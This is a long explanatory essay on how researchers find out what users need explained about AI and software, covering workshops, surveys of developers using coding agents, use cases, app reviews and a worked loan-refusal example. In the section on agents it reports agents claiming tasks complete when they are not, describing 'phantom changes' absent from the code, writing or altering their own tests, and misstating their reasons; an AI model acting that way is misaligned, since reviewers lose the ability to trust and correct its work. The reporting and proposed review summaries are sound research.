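Participants repeatedly asked whether the example reflected what the AI could actually do. Sun and colleagues advise choosing examples that show a system's true capabilities, including its limitations and errors, because the choice can sway the discussion. If Alex's code had been perfect, people might have asked about speed and supported languages but not about how to spot a mistake. The team didn't run comparison workshops with error-free examples, so this advice comes from experience rather than a measured effect.

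One of their pictures contains another error, which the paper doesn't discuss. According to a comment in the code, it counts prime numbers, but it only checks whether a single number is prime. A participant in one of the workshops on English instructions asked why the AI thought its code had met the requirement. This error may or may not have prompted the question, but it is hard to imagine someone asking it about flawless code.

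Pointing out the bug gave everyone something to react to, but it also prevented the researchers from finding out whether anyone would have noticed the bug unaided.

In the second half of each workshop, participants discussed four possible features. Two were quite concrete. In one, a wavy line marked code in which the model had low confidence. In the other, highlighting showed which parts of the input had most influenced a piece of output. The other two features were deliberately open. One was a mostly empty table for documentation about the AI, and the other was a picture of Alex among his colleagues, with the question of what he would want to know about their use of the system.

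The concrete designs produced suggestions that a developer could act on, most of them improvements to the designs participants were shown. Participants wanted to see the alternatives the model had considered and why it was uncertain. They also suggested that the system ask the programmer what to do about a doubtful line, and that it highlight whole lines instead of fragments. The picture of colleagues produced 111 responses on a much wider range of subjects, such as how teammates had tested the AI, what errors they had met, and whether a person or the AI had written a given piece of code. These ideas were further from anything a team could build soon.

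Sun's team drew a specific design where a technique already existed and left gaps where they had little to go on. They recommend testing such materials carefully in advance. A team that hasn't yet decided what to explain would do well to start with a design that has gaps, since a polished picture of a wavy line suggests that uncertainty is what needs explaining.

### What a specialist needs to react to

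Both studies gave specialists a familiar kind of work and asked what would help them do it. The fraud experts knew their work well enough to assess a list of requirements, but they still wanted cases. The programmers had a case and wanted assurance that the AI's part in it was realistic. A useful scenario for specialists therefore needs a task with realistic details, a specific output from the system, and a decision that depends on that output, such as whether Lena should block the payment or whether Alex should use the code. Without such a decision, asking participants "What would you like to know?" only shows what they are curious about.

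The wording of the question also affects the findings. Sun's facilitators asked what Alex would want to ask about "the model/AI", and most of the resulting categories concern the model. Cirqueira's team began with how analysts review cases and ended up with tasks. When the facilitator in Sun's workshops turned to Alex's colleagues, the same participants began to talk about testing and who had written the code.

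For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents, which are programs that plan and carry out software tasks by editing files and running commands. One open question asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and another asked for the one thing they would fix or add. Of the 90 people who answered both, 28% mentioned being able to see what the agent does and why when they answered the first question, but only 14% did when they answered the second. Similarly, 32% mentioned limits on what agents may do in their first answer and 12% in their second. Reliability came up about equally often in both.

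The second question allowed only one improvement, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a team that had asked only that question would have concluded that few developers cared about seeing what an agent was doing. Asking people to imagine handing over more work seems to make them think about what they would no longer see.

### From snippets to agents

Sun's findings are about an earlier kind of tool. TransCoder translated between 30% and 70% of programs correctly, depending on the languages, and a programmer could read its whole output in a minute. An agent may change dozens of files, run tests and submit the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change that colleagues review before adding it to the shared code. Wu's team cite a 2025 industry survey in which 31% of developers used agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

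Several of the older needs persist. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports what 17 experienced developers said in mid-2025 about supervising agents. They still didn't know how much detail to put in an instruction. One kept telling the agent to use Python even though this seemed obvious. Another found that a high-level plan produced high-level code that missed the point. The workshops raised the same "input" and "how to" questions, but developers now ask them about whole projects.

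Users' questions about data have partly shifted from what a model was trained on to what they send it. In the workshops, people asked where the training code had come from. Some of Dhanorkar's participants wanted to know what happened to the data they were sending to an agent, especially customers' data.

Users can now more easily ask an agent why it did something, but they have more trouble establishing the real reason. Many agents describe their reasoning as they work, but one developer estimated that the agent was wrong about why it had done something about a tenth of the time, and still sounded very confident. Most participants never made a point of reading these descriptions as the agent worked. Many relied on its plan instead and assumed that the agent had followed it. In *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), participants expected agents to communicate openly and without being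 asked, to make up for being a "black box", but this would help only if what the agents said matched what they had done.

The newer needs are mostly about the agent's work:

- **What did it change?** In Wu's survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Half had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested.
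- **Is it finished?** About 41% often saw an agent report that a task was complete when parts were missing or broken.
- **What did it test?** Dhanorkar's team found that developers sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That is risky if the agent wrote the tests itself.
- **Where should I check?** More than half of Wu's respondents had difficulty reviewing large changes, and about as many struggled to spot problems in code that looked plausible.
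- **What else did it do?** An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any trace in the finished code.

For very large changes, a list of edited lines may not be enough. *Rasoi* (2026) explores a tool that uses pictures to show how an agent has changed the structure of a codebase, such as the connections between its parts. Twelve developers tried the tool on their own projects for a week.

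Most of these needs are new to XAI but familiar to programmers. People who review a colleague's code have long wanted to know why a change was necessary and whether anyone tested it, and they could ask the colleague. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven needs researchers had identified before coding agents existed, including the reason for a change and whether a different solution would be better. It adds four that agents make more pressing. These are evidence of testing, the effects on other code, whether the description matches the change, and which AI produced the change. Only the last has no equivalent in the older studies the paper compares.

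Sun's participants had already asked for something similar. They wanted to know whether a person or the AI had written a piece of code, which was then one of 111 ideas.

The mismatch between description and change is a particular problem with agents. Estes and colleagues cite an analysis of 23,247 pull requests written by agents, in which the most common inconsistency was a "phantom change", work that appeared in the description but not in the code. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary could approve a repair that doesn't exist.

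They therefore propose extracting a short summary from the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of what it read, changed and ran. The summary would list the checks the agent ran after its last edit and show whether these were the project's own tests or a script the agent had written. It would also show whether the agent had altered any checks. It would help a reviewer decide where to look by showing whether the agent had examined the code that depends on each changed part. Every item would point to a step in the record, and the summary would label the agent's stated reasons as its own explanation, not as fact.

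The record can show which model did the work, but for most of the other needs it contains only clues that a reviewer has to interpret, and it can't show which colleague has the expertise to judge the change. Estes and colleagues derived these needs from earlier studies and haven't yet tested the summaries with reviewers. When they do, they plan mainly to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, which is a better test than whether reviewers like the summaries.

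### What developers name and what they look at

Developers' answers about agents only partly show what they need explained. The most common wish in Wu's survey, in 66% of the answers about autonomy, was for more reliable agents, which is a request for a better product. 19% wanted a way to undo an agent's mistakes. About 35% wanted to see what agents do and why, which explanations can address most directly.

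People also seem to ask about trouble they have already had. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent was using too much time or money, 63% wanted it to check with them when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of other developers. Wu's team found no such link for risky commands. Among developers who said they reviewed most or all of an agent's code carefully, 61% still often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or going online, without a close look. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to do so. An interviewer who asked these developers what they wanted explained might hear much more about code than about commands.

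Watching people work can fill some of this gap. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) describes three developers on unfamiliar tasks who closely watched the agent's decisions and what the program did, but didn't necessarily review the code. Two of them rejected extra software that the agent tried to install. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants who had followed an agent live went back to review how it had gathered information for only 7% of its responses, so they probably would have had little use for an explanation of every file it had read. Some wanted more help with debugging and testing.

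*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) combines evidence of what ten experienced developers asked an agent, what they did, and what they could explain afterwards. The last can reveal needs that nobody mentions, as when a developer approves a change and then can't say how it works.

A workshop could use the same idea. Alex's scenario might now look like this:

> Alex asks an agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice, then goes to a meeting. Two hours later, the agent reports that it has fixed the fault and that all tests pass. It has changed 31 files and altered how the shop rounds prices. The test for double charges is a script that the agent wrote itself.

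Participants would first see only the agent's report and the changed code, and write down what Alex needs to know before he approves the work. The facilitator would then reveal the home-made test and the new rounding rule, and ask again. An ordinary interview could easily miss any question that appeared only in the second round. Sun's facilitators revealed the bug at the start, which made sense for people seeing such a system for the first time, but with agents, researchers also need to know what people overlook.

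The report, the code and the mistakes should come from a real, recent run of an agent. If the facilitator invents them, the workshop will mostly test whether developers notice the mistakes the facilitator had in mind.

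## Use cases, surveys and app reviews: which method finds which needs

A workshop like the ones with Alex needs a facilitator, a realistic example and an hour of several people's time. A team could instead send out a questionnaire, interview a few users or read complaints in app stores, and each method might reveal different needs. Researchers in requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing what software must do, have started to compare these methods. For *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?*, Chazette, Klünder and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 practitioners, who all recommended a user-centred approach, but a team still has to choose how to find out what its users need.

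Most of the evidence concerns ordinary software, such as a program for designing electrical grids, Microsoft Teams and a company's personnel system. The main exception is a study of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant, which all rely on AI. The findings about methods probably apply to AI systems better than the findings about which needs are common, because users of a personnel system, for example, rarely need to know what it has learned about them.

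Several of the studies use the five categories of need from *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (Droste, Deters and colleagues, 2024): interaction (how to do something), system behaviour (what the software does and why), domain knowledge (such as unfamiliar terms), privacy and security, and the user interface. These researchers count anything a user wants explained as a need, even if she can reach her goal without the explanation, so their totals probably include things users were merely curious about. Most of them belong to one group in Hannover, which makes their numbers easier to compare but less independent.

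### Marking the unclear steps

A use case describes step by step how someone reaches a goal with software. The usual template has a name, the conditions at the start and end, a numbered main scenario, and extensions for when events depart from that scenario. Companies often write use cases before they have anything to try out, so a team could use them to look for explanation needs very early.

In *How Use Case Tables Enable the Elicitation of Explanation Needs* (released November 2026), Burgath, Vahlhaus and colleagues (2027) tried this with 13 employees with technical backgrounds at Avacon Netz, a German grid operator. The participants read six use cases for Envilio, a specialist program for designing electrical grids that the company had recently introduced, and six for Microsoft Teams, which they already used every day. The researchers treated both as ordinary software. After an introduction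 to the five categories, participants went through the steps and typed a note beside any they wanted explained. This took 40 to 50 minutes.

The made-up use case below shows how it works. A user is accepting next week's training plan in a fitness app.

| Step | Text of the use case | Reader's note | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user opens next week's plan. | – | – |
| 2 | The system calculates the sessions from her recent results. | How far back does it look? | System behaviour |
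| 3 | The system shows the plan and its load score. | What is a load score? | Domain knowledge |
| 4 | The user accepts the plan. | Can I still move a session afterwards? | Interaction |
| 5 | The system saves the plan and shares it with her training group. | Who can see it? | Privacy and security |
| 4a | If the user reports pain, the system removes some exercises. | Very good | No need |

Someone reading a use case doesn't have to remember where she once got stuck, because the step is in front of her. But she can only question what the author wrote down. If step 5 had said only "The system saves the plan", she would have had no reason to ask who could see it. One researcher wrote all twelve use cases in the study and another reviewed them, so the participants' questions depended partly on how much detail those two included.

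The participants wrote 165 notes. The researchers divided these into 173 separate points, rejected 20, including remarks such as "very good", and counted the other 153 as explanation needs. The use cases had 143 steps, so some people must have commented on the same step, and their questions may overlap. But each of the 13 participants could comment on every step, and they used fewer than one in ten of these 1,859 chances, which suggests that they weren't asking for explanations out of politeness.

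| Category | Envilio | Microsoft Teams | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System behaviour | 47 | 20 | 67 |
| Interaction | 35 | 17 | 52 |
| Domain knowledge | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Privacy and security | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| User interface | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 105 | 48 | 153 |

Envilio produced more than twice as many needs as Teams, although its use cases had nine fewer steps. Envilio may be harder to understand, since it is for specialists and Teams is for the general public. Or people may have had fewer questions about Teams because they had used it for longer. The study can't separate these explanations. Almost none of the needs concerned the user interface, which is easier to explain because a use case doesn't describe what the screen looks like.

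Two coders sorted the points independently and chose the same category 76% of the time. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72, which is substantial by a common convention. Burgath and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had expressed their needs clearly, but the evidence is fairly indirect. Two explainability researchers can agree that "Why does it do this?" concerns system behaviour without knowing what "this" refers to, which a developer would need to know.

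The researchers also compare their result of about 12 needs per person with earlier studies that used the same categories. Participants named about ten needs each in one set of focus groups and only about five in another. If focus groups can differ that much, a comparison between methods is not very informative unless all participants discuss the same software.

### Nine interviews and 188 questionnaires

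In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025) used the same software for every method. Employees of a large German IT consulting company took part in focus groups, interviews or an online survey about the web-based personnel system they used at work, which is ordinary software.

In the version that worked best, people first named needs freely, then saw the categories with examples and could add to their answers. The hours in the table combine the time of the participants and any moderator, but don't include the time spent sorting the answers afterwards.

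| Method | People | Distinct needs before seeing the categories | Hours | Distinct needs in total | Hours in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Focus group | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 27 | 6.1 |
| Interviews | 9 | 96 | 7.6 | 133 | 11.6 |
| Survey | 188 | 327 | 35.4 | 364 | 39.0 |

The survey found the most needs, but the interviews found more per hour. Before people saw the categories, the interviews produced about 12.7 distinct needs per hour, the survey 9.2 and the focus group 5.9. The six people in a focus group have to share the time because only one can speak at a time.

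Seeing the categories helped nine interviewees think of 37 more needs, the same number it added among 188 survey respondents. A separate group of nine saw the categories from the start and came up with 105 needs, compared with 133 for the interviewees who saw them later. Obaidi and colleagues suggest that an early list limits what people think of. That is plausible, and it fits the order in which the hospital team used its question bank. But each group had only nine people and Obaidi and colleagues ran no significance tests, so the difference could also be due to who was in each group.

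The methods also differed in the kinds of need they found. The next table counts the distinct needs found after people had seen the categories. The study added two categories of its own, missing features and business.

| Category | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System behaviour | 4 (15%) | 27 (20%) | 77 (21%) |
| Interaction | 4 (15%) | 14 (11%) | 52 (14%) |
| Missing feature | 6 (22%) | 16 (12%) | 58 (16%) |
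| Domain knowledge | 8 (30%) | 54 (41%) | 102 (28%) |
| Business | 0 | 0 | 9 (2%) |
| Security and privacy | 2 (7%) | 3 (2%) | 4 (1%) |
| User interface | 3 (11%) | 19 (14%) | 62 (17%) |

The paper attributes business needs mainly to the focus groups in its discussion section, but its counts show them only in the survey. Interviews were especially good at drawing out questions about domain knowledge, perhaps because an interviewer can ask what someone means by an unclear term. The focus group percentages are almost meaningless because 7% represents only two needs.

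Interviews and the survey had surprisingly few individual needs in common. Both methods found 25 of them, while 105 came up only in interviews and 336 only in the survey. The researchers conclude that a company with enough resources should combine the two. This is sensible, but the size of the overlap depends on which answers count as the same need. One engineer decided this, consulting a second in doubtful cases, and nobody measured whether another person would have decided differently. An engineer who split needs more finely would have found more of them and less overlap.

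Only 277 of the 895 people who started the survey finished it, and many left when it introduced explainability. The researchers then discarded answers they considered unusable, including "I have no needs". This makes sense for collecting needs, but it means the survey can't show how many employees wanted nothing explained.

### Starting from complaints

Asking people about AI directly has an extra difficulty, which Eiband met in a field study in Germany and India. Words like "algorithm" and "personalisation" often weren't part of laypeople's vocabulary. For Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020), in *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, the solution was to begin with what people had already written in their own words:

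1. In August 2018 they collected 45,448 recent reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant from the American Google Play Store.
2. They kept reviews with at most three stars and a negative tone. After further cleaning, 9,960 remained.
3. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, sorted these into 104 topics. Two researchers read the ten most typical reviews of each.
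4. They set aside topics about bugs and ordinary usability faults. This left 30 problems connected with the apps' algorithmic decisions.
5. They turned each problem into a scenario of one to three sentences. In one, a couple choose a scenic route and Google Maps switches to the shortest one on the way.
6. In an online survey, 286 people each received ten of the scenarios at random. They said whether they had experienced something similar and, if so, how they had coped and what the app could have done to help.

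The researchers could check the reviews against the survey. Of 220 people who saw a scenario about Facebook's algorithm, 138 had been in such a situation. Of 199 who saw one about Google Assistant, 43 had, although only about a ninth of the participants used the Assistant every week.

It also showed that people asked for control more often than for explanations. When Facebook's algorithm was the problem, they made 43 suggestions for controlling the news feed and 18 for explaining it. Google Maps users wanted early warning of difficult stretches (16 mentions) and wanted the app to ask before changing their route (8 mentions). An interviewer who asked only "What should Google Maps explain?" could easily have missed that last request.

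Eiband and colleagues point out that people who write reviews may not be typical users, and that a short sample can miss rare problems. They tried to correct for this with the survey, but its participants were 24.5 years old on average. Filtering for low ratings also excluded satisfied users, including any who misunderstood the app. For example, it would exclude a five-star review from a Freeletics user who happily and wrongly believes that a human trainer reads her comments.

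Reviewers don't mention explanation needs very often either. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2023) reports 77 cases in 1,730 reviews, or about one in 22. A newer collection has needs in 2,185 of its 4,495 reviews, but its creators selected those reviews from 90,000 to include many needs. Obaidi, Herrmann and Schneider (2026), in *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, used this collection to develop a more detailed classification. They give each need four labels, because a question such as why an update removed the offline mode concerns a point in time, a feature and a part of the system. Two raters who tried the first version agreed on all four labels for only 35 of 104 reviews chosen for the test, and the researchers then revised the categories.

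Companies can automate part of this work. *Automating Explanation Need Management in App Reviews* (Obaidi, Voß and colleagues, 2025) describes a navigation-app case in which a filter for certain words and phrases proposed a category for each need, and requirements engineers checked the result.

### Imagined needs and free offers

Someone who has never used a training app may tell an interviewer that she would want every plan explained, then never open an explanation when she uses one. This is an example of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would want or do in an imagined situation and what they want or do in a real one. The term comes from economics. Much of the work covered in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a two-part review, is about people who say they would pay more for something than they really do. According to its second part, slightly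 more than half of the choice experiments that tested for the bias found clear signs of it. The rest found no significant bias or had mixed results.

People may ask for explanations they will never read, or fail to foresee when they will badly need one. *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations* (2024) reports interviews with people about search engines. The participants felt no need for explanations in day-to-day searches, but one definitely wanted to know why a page had come up if the search was about something like blood pressure. Two others couldn't grasp what an explanation of a search result would be. A general question such as "Would you like explanations?" would not have revealed any of this.

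An obvious remedy is to show people specific explanations and ask which they would like, but they tend to say yes to everything because saying yes seems to have no downside. Droste and colleagues named this the "why-not mentality". It may partly explain why the six paediatricians rated nearly every item as important.

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that addressed both problems. Participants used software in which they could get an explanation at any point, and the researchers recorded which ones they requested. Reading an explanation interrupted what they were doing, so they had a reason not to ask for everything. The drawback is that someone has to write explanations for the whole system before finding out which ones people need.

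An easier remedy is to ask about past events. Droste's team let participants choose software they used and describe their experiences with it. In the critical incident technique, which Eiband tried in three studies, people describe one event in detail, such as the last time an app did something that annoyed them. Eiband's survey on the four apps also avoided some of the bias, because participants who had never been in a situation skipped the questions about it.

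The methods differ in how much they leave to the imagination:

| Method | What people have to imagine | Main remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question about a planned system | The system, the situation and their reaction | Hypothetical bias |
| Choice of ready-made explanations | When they would use them | Accepting everything |
| Use case for software they know | How each step looks in practice | Mistaken memories of the software |
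| Question about a recent experience | Nothing | Forgetting |
| Reviews that people wrote unprompted | Nothing | Missing everyone who doesn't write |
| Record of the explanations people open | Nothing | Missing needs that people don't notice |

The row about memory comes from Burgath and colleagues. A daily Teams user who has forgotten that a step exists may come across it in the use case and ask for an explanation she would never want at work.

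The better remedies all need something that people can already use. For a product that doesn't exist yet, a team has to rely on use cases, scenarios or prototypes, where hypothetical bias is likely to be strongest. Asking people about the closest experience they've already had can help. For example, a designer of home sensors could ask older people about the last time a relative worried about them for no reason.

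### Signs that someone is stuck

People's behaviour can also reveal a need for explanation. Deters and colleagues asked 66 people to name the last three software systems they had used and what they would have liked explained in each. For each need, participants described what they had done and felt at that moment. From the answers, the researchers compiled a catalogue of 17 signs in users' behaviour, 8 system events such as crashes or unusually long loading times, 6 physical reactions and 8 emotions. The participants chose the software themselves, so the catalogue isn't specific to AI.

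The most common sign was moving back and forth between screens, for instance while searching the settings. Participants also often gave up on an action halfway. When they didn't understand why the software had produced a result, some repeated the action to see what would happen.

These signs cover some needs much better than others. Participants described a recognisable behaviour or event for 82 of 99 needs about interaction and about nine in ten needs about system behaviour, but for only 1 in 11 needs about privacy and security and 4 in 15 about domain knowledge. A person who wonders who can read her data may keep using the system as before, so a team that relied on usage data would hardly ever notice her question.

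Deters and colleagues want to use the signs in tests of prototypes, in data from finished products, and eventually to trigger explanations automatically. They haven't tested how well any of this works. Their survey started from needs for explanation and asked about behaviour, whereas software would have to infer the needs from the behaviour. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sessions with an app involve such a need, and that users move back and forth in 15 of them. If users also do so in 95 of the other 950 sessions, perhaps because they are comparing two training plans, only 15 of 110 alerts will be right. A follow-up interview, which the researchers suggest for prototype tests, would identify the false alerts, but an automatic trigger would interrupt 95 sessions with explanations nobody needed.

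The catalogue also depends on what people remember doing. Deters and colleagues expect that observing users would reveal further signs they aren't aware of. An earlier attempt to detect needs from biometric data, such as skin conductance, wasn't reliable enough.

### From a count to a requirement

A team with 153 needs on its list, or 364, doesn't know how many of them users actually have. Burgath's team plan to check whether the needs that readers mark also arise when people use the software. An older experiment they cite gives reason for caution. Hornbæk and colleagues had experts look for usability problems by reading use cases, then compared the results with a test in which people thought aloud. Only 24% of the types of problem appeared in both. Another 42% were found only by reading use cases, and these could be problems that the test missed or problems that no user would ever have.

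The number of needs a method finds also doesn't show which ones matter. In the survey about the personnel system, people mentioned one need 17 times. The study treats such repetition as redundancy and favors methods that produce more distinct needs per hour, but a team deciding what to explain first would want to know how often each need came up. Frequency can also mislead, because a rarely mentioned need may be serious. Security and privacy made up only 1% of the survey's distinct needs, but an employee who misunderstands who can see her sick notes may have a more serious problem than one who can't interpret an icon.

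Some needs can't be met with an explanation at all. The 58 missing features in the personnel survey are an example, as are the requests for Google Assistant to get better at understanding speech. For others, the company may not have the information or may not want to disclose it. (And even an explanation that meets a stated need may not improve anyone's understanding.)

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, June 2026) gives a guideline for a later step, writing a requirement once a team has identified a need. A requirement can call for a direct reply to the user, an explanation in the app, or a change to the system that removes the need. It should be unambiguous, clear, understandable, verifiable, readable, structured, singular (covering only one thing), objective and complete, with defined terms. The researchers chose these ten properties based on published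 standards and research, interviews with three developers and a survey of 20 practitioners.

For the fitness app, "The system should explain light weeks appropriately" would be a poor requirement for several reasons. A better version, which a developer can build and a tester can check, might be "When a plan contains at least 30% less training than the previous week's, the plan screen states why in one sentence."

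The researchers also made a tool that follows the guideline. A language model drafts a requirement from a review or a statement of the need, scores it on each property and suggests improvements. The engineer then revises it. Six practitioners wrote requirements in an average of 1 minute 25 seconds with the tool, 23.5% less than the 1 minute 51 seconds they took without it. However, all six wrote three requirements by hand before using the tool, so practice may explain some of the gain. Eighteen developers compared the requirements and found no significant difference in quality.

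The practitioners in the survey had ranked correctness among the most important properties, but Obaidi and colleagues left it out of the guideline. Nobody can tell from the text of a requirement whether it matches what the user needed. One of the tool's weakest results was a requirement for "error-free quantity information for juices in the shopping list", based on a complaint about a shopping-list app. This describes a fault in the data that the developers would have to correct whether or not the app explained anything.

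## A refused loan: guidance for data scientists compared with design from users' needs

Once a team has written its requirements, a data scientist usually builds the explanations, choosing from dozens of techniques. Companies and research groups have published taxonomies, decision trees and software toolkits to help with the choice. A prominent example is AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit that IBM released in 2019 with eight techniques and a decision tree for choosing among them.

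*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) starts from much the same observation as the designers in the earlier cases, that different people need different explanations. A doctor may want to see similar patients, a refused loan applicant wants to know what would reverse the decision, and a regulator cares about the system as a whole. A designer would ask these people what they need to know, whereas someone using IBM's tree answers a few questions and arrives at an algorithm. The two groups of researchers overlap, since Vera Liao, who led the work on the question bank, is one of the toolkit's 20 authors.

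### The choices in IBM's decision tree

The data scientist starts at the top of the tree and picks a branch at each level. The examples in this table are from an imaginary bank.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static or interactive | One fixed explanation, such as a letter | An explanation the reader can question further |
| Data or model | What the bank's past applications look like | What the model does with an application |
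| One output or the whole model | Why this applicant got this score | How the model scores people in general |
| Built in or added afterwards | A model people can read as it stands, such as a short list of rules | A separate method that explains a finished model |

To explain a single output afterwards, the data scientist then chooses between showing similar cases and showing the inputs that mattered. To explain a whole model afterwards, she chooses between a simpler stand-in model and a visualisation. Some branches, including the interactive one in 2019, end in a question mark, which means that the toolkit had no method of that kind.

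The choice between building explanations into the model and adding them afterwards matters most, because it can determine which model the bank builds. A short list of rules may need no separate explanation method, while a bank that already runs a neural network usually has to add one. Readable models also have limits. Data Responsibly's *Principles for Making Transparent Algorithmic Systems*, a page from an American research project, cites a finding that tree diagrams were very poor at helping people identify the most important attribute. It also suggests that a neural network with a few nodes may be easier to follow than a very long list of rules.

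Arya and colleagues show how three people in a bank example would use the tree. A loan officer wants to check the model's approval of an applicant called Alice. He chooses an explanation of one output, added afterwards and based on similar cases. This leads him to ProtoDash, which finds comparable past applicants. If earlier loan officers wrote down their reasons, he could instead use TED, which learns to give reasons in the same language. Bob, whose loan the bank refused, makes the same choices as the loan officer until the last branch, where he chooses an explanation based on inputs instead of similar cases. This leads him to CEM, the contrastive method that the hospital team used. A bank executive who wants to understand the model's general behaviour is led to ProfWeight, which uses a complex model to improve a simpler one that people can read.

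These matches are sensible, but Bob and his wishes are imaginary. Arya and colleagues say that they let him choose for himself only to keep the story simple, and that a data scientist would normally choose with Bob's needs in mind. The tree has no step for finding out what those needs are.

### The toolkit since 2019

By September 2021 the toolkit had ten techniques, including LIME and SHAP, and about 26,000 downloads, according to Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), in *AI Explainability 360*. A large financial institution had asked IBM to train its new data science team, and the team wanted to answer four questions about each of its models:

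1. Which features matter most in general?
2. Which features drove this decision?
3. Which features could change slightly and alter the decision?
4. Do similar inputs lead to the same decision?

The toolkit had at least one technique for each question, but IBM's researchers learned that the toolkit itself had inspired some of the questions. Questions that come from a list of techniques will nearly always have a technique to answer them, so the match is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers count the toolkit's influence as a benefit because it helped the team think about the problem. That is reasonable, since "explain the model" is too vague to build anything from. But only the second and third questions are close to anything a refused applicant would ask the bank.

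IBM has mostly extended the tree rather than replaced it. The latest release, version 0.3.0, dates from July 2023, according to Safety CLI, a database of software packages. It covers time series as well as tables, text and images. The project's PyPI page, *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, still refers confused users to the taxonomy tree. It also warns that techniques needing different versions of Python may not work in the same installation. The loan officer's ProtoDash needs Python 3.10 and Bob's CEM needs 3.6, so a bank that wanted to serve both men would have to maintain two installations.

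IBM has a separate toolkit for language models. In *ICX360*, Wei, Luss and colleagues (2025) use the old taxonomy to classify the toolkit's three techniques as explanations of one output, added afterwards. They add three dimensions: how much access the data scientist has to the model, how finely to divide the input, and how finely to divide the output. If a bank's language model summarised an applicant's correspondence, one technique could score each sentence by its influence on the summary, and another could look for small prompt changes that would produce a contradictory summary.

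Wei and colleagues don't count single tokens, the fragments of text a language model processes, as interpretable units, because a token often means nothing by itself. This is an improvement for readers, but all three new dimensions describe the model and its text, so the data scientist has to work out separately who will read the explanation and why.

### One refusal, two explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the following formula and lends to anyone who reaches 60:

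Score = 40 + 2 × years in job − 10 × missed payments + 0.5 × income in thousands

Nadia has been in her job for 3 years, has 2 missed payments on record and earns 40 thousand a year. Her score is 40 + 6 − 20 + 20 = 46, so the bank refuses her a loan.

The data scientist produces a feature attribution by comparing Nadia with the average applicant, who scores 67. With a formula this simple, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between Nadia's value and the average.

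| Input | Nadia | Average applicant | Calculation | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 2 × (3 − 5) | −4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −10 × (2 − 0.5) | −15 |
| Income in thousands | 40 | 44 | 0.5 × (40 − 44) | −2 |
| Score | 46 | 67 | 46 − 67 | −21 |

Missed payments clearly hurt Nadia's application the most. Lenders in the United States already have to give refused applicants a specific reason. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022) note in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* that lenders take this reason from a standard list of codes, which includes one for too many recently opened accounts with balances. Nadia's code would presumably be the one for missed payments.

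However, the bank refused Nadia because she scored below 60, and the three contributions only explain why she scored less than the average applicant. Someone who scored 62 would also have a negative total but would get the loan.

The contributions also depend on whom Nadia is compared with. Suppose the data scientist compares her with a typical successful applicant, who has 6 years in the job, no missed payments and an income of 50 thousand, for a score of 77. Nadia's contributions are now −6, −20 and −5. Both sets of numbers are correct. Nadia might conclude from the earlier −15 that an average payment record would have got her the loan. She would be right (46 + 15 = 61), but this doesn't help her, because the average is half a missed payment, which no applicant can have.

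If Nadia asks what would have changed the result, she needs different facts. She is 14 points short. Seven more years in her job would be enough, and so would 28 thousand more in income. With one fewer missed payment she would score only 56, but with none she would score 66, which is enough.

An algorithm that looks for the smallest sufficient change has to compare years with money, so the data scientist must put them on a common scale. If applicants typically differ by 4 years in the job and by 10 thousand in income, then 7 more years in the job is a smaller change (1.75 typical differences) than 28 thousand more in income (2.8). Nadia would get a letter advising her to wait seven years, although she might find it much easier to get a better-paid job. Data Responsibly gives a more extreme example, a counterfactual explanation that requires an applicant to earn ten times as much.

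IBM's tree doesn't help with the choice between these two explanations. Arya and colleagues put LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations in the same category because each explains one output afterwards in terms of its inputs. Bob got a counterfactual-style explanation in 2019 because CEM and a variant for images were the toolkit's only techniques on that branch. IBM has since added LIME and SHAP, so a data scientist who follows Bob's path could now just as well give him a list of contributions.

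### What Nadia would ask the bank

The bank could also start with its refused applicants. It might interview a dozen of them about the refusal, write explainability scenarios as Wolf suggests, or compare what applicants know with what the loan department knows, as Eiband's team did with users and employees at Freeletics. Imagine that most of them need answers to these questions:

- Which payments does the bank think I missed?
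- How long will they count against me?
- Can a person look at my application again?
- When is it worth applying again?

The first answer could change the rest. Suppose Nadia missed only one payment, and the bank counted somebody else's missed payment as hers. Her true score is then 56, because missed payments should have contributed −5 instead of −15. She needs 2 more years or 8 thousand more in income, instead of 7 years or 28 thousand. Both techniques correctly explained what the formula did with her data, but the data were wrong. Nadia can discover this only if the bank shows her which payments it counted.

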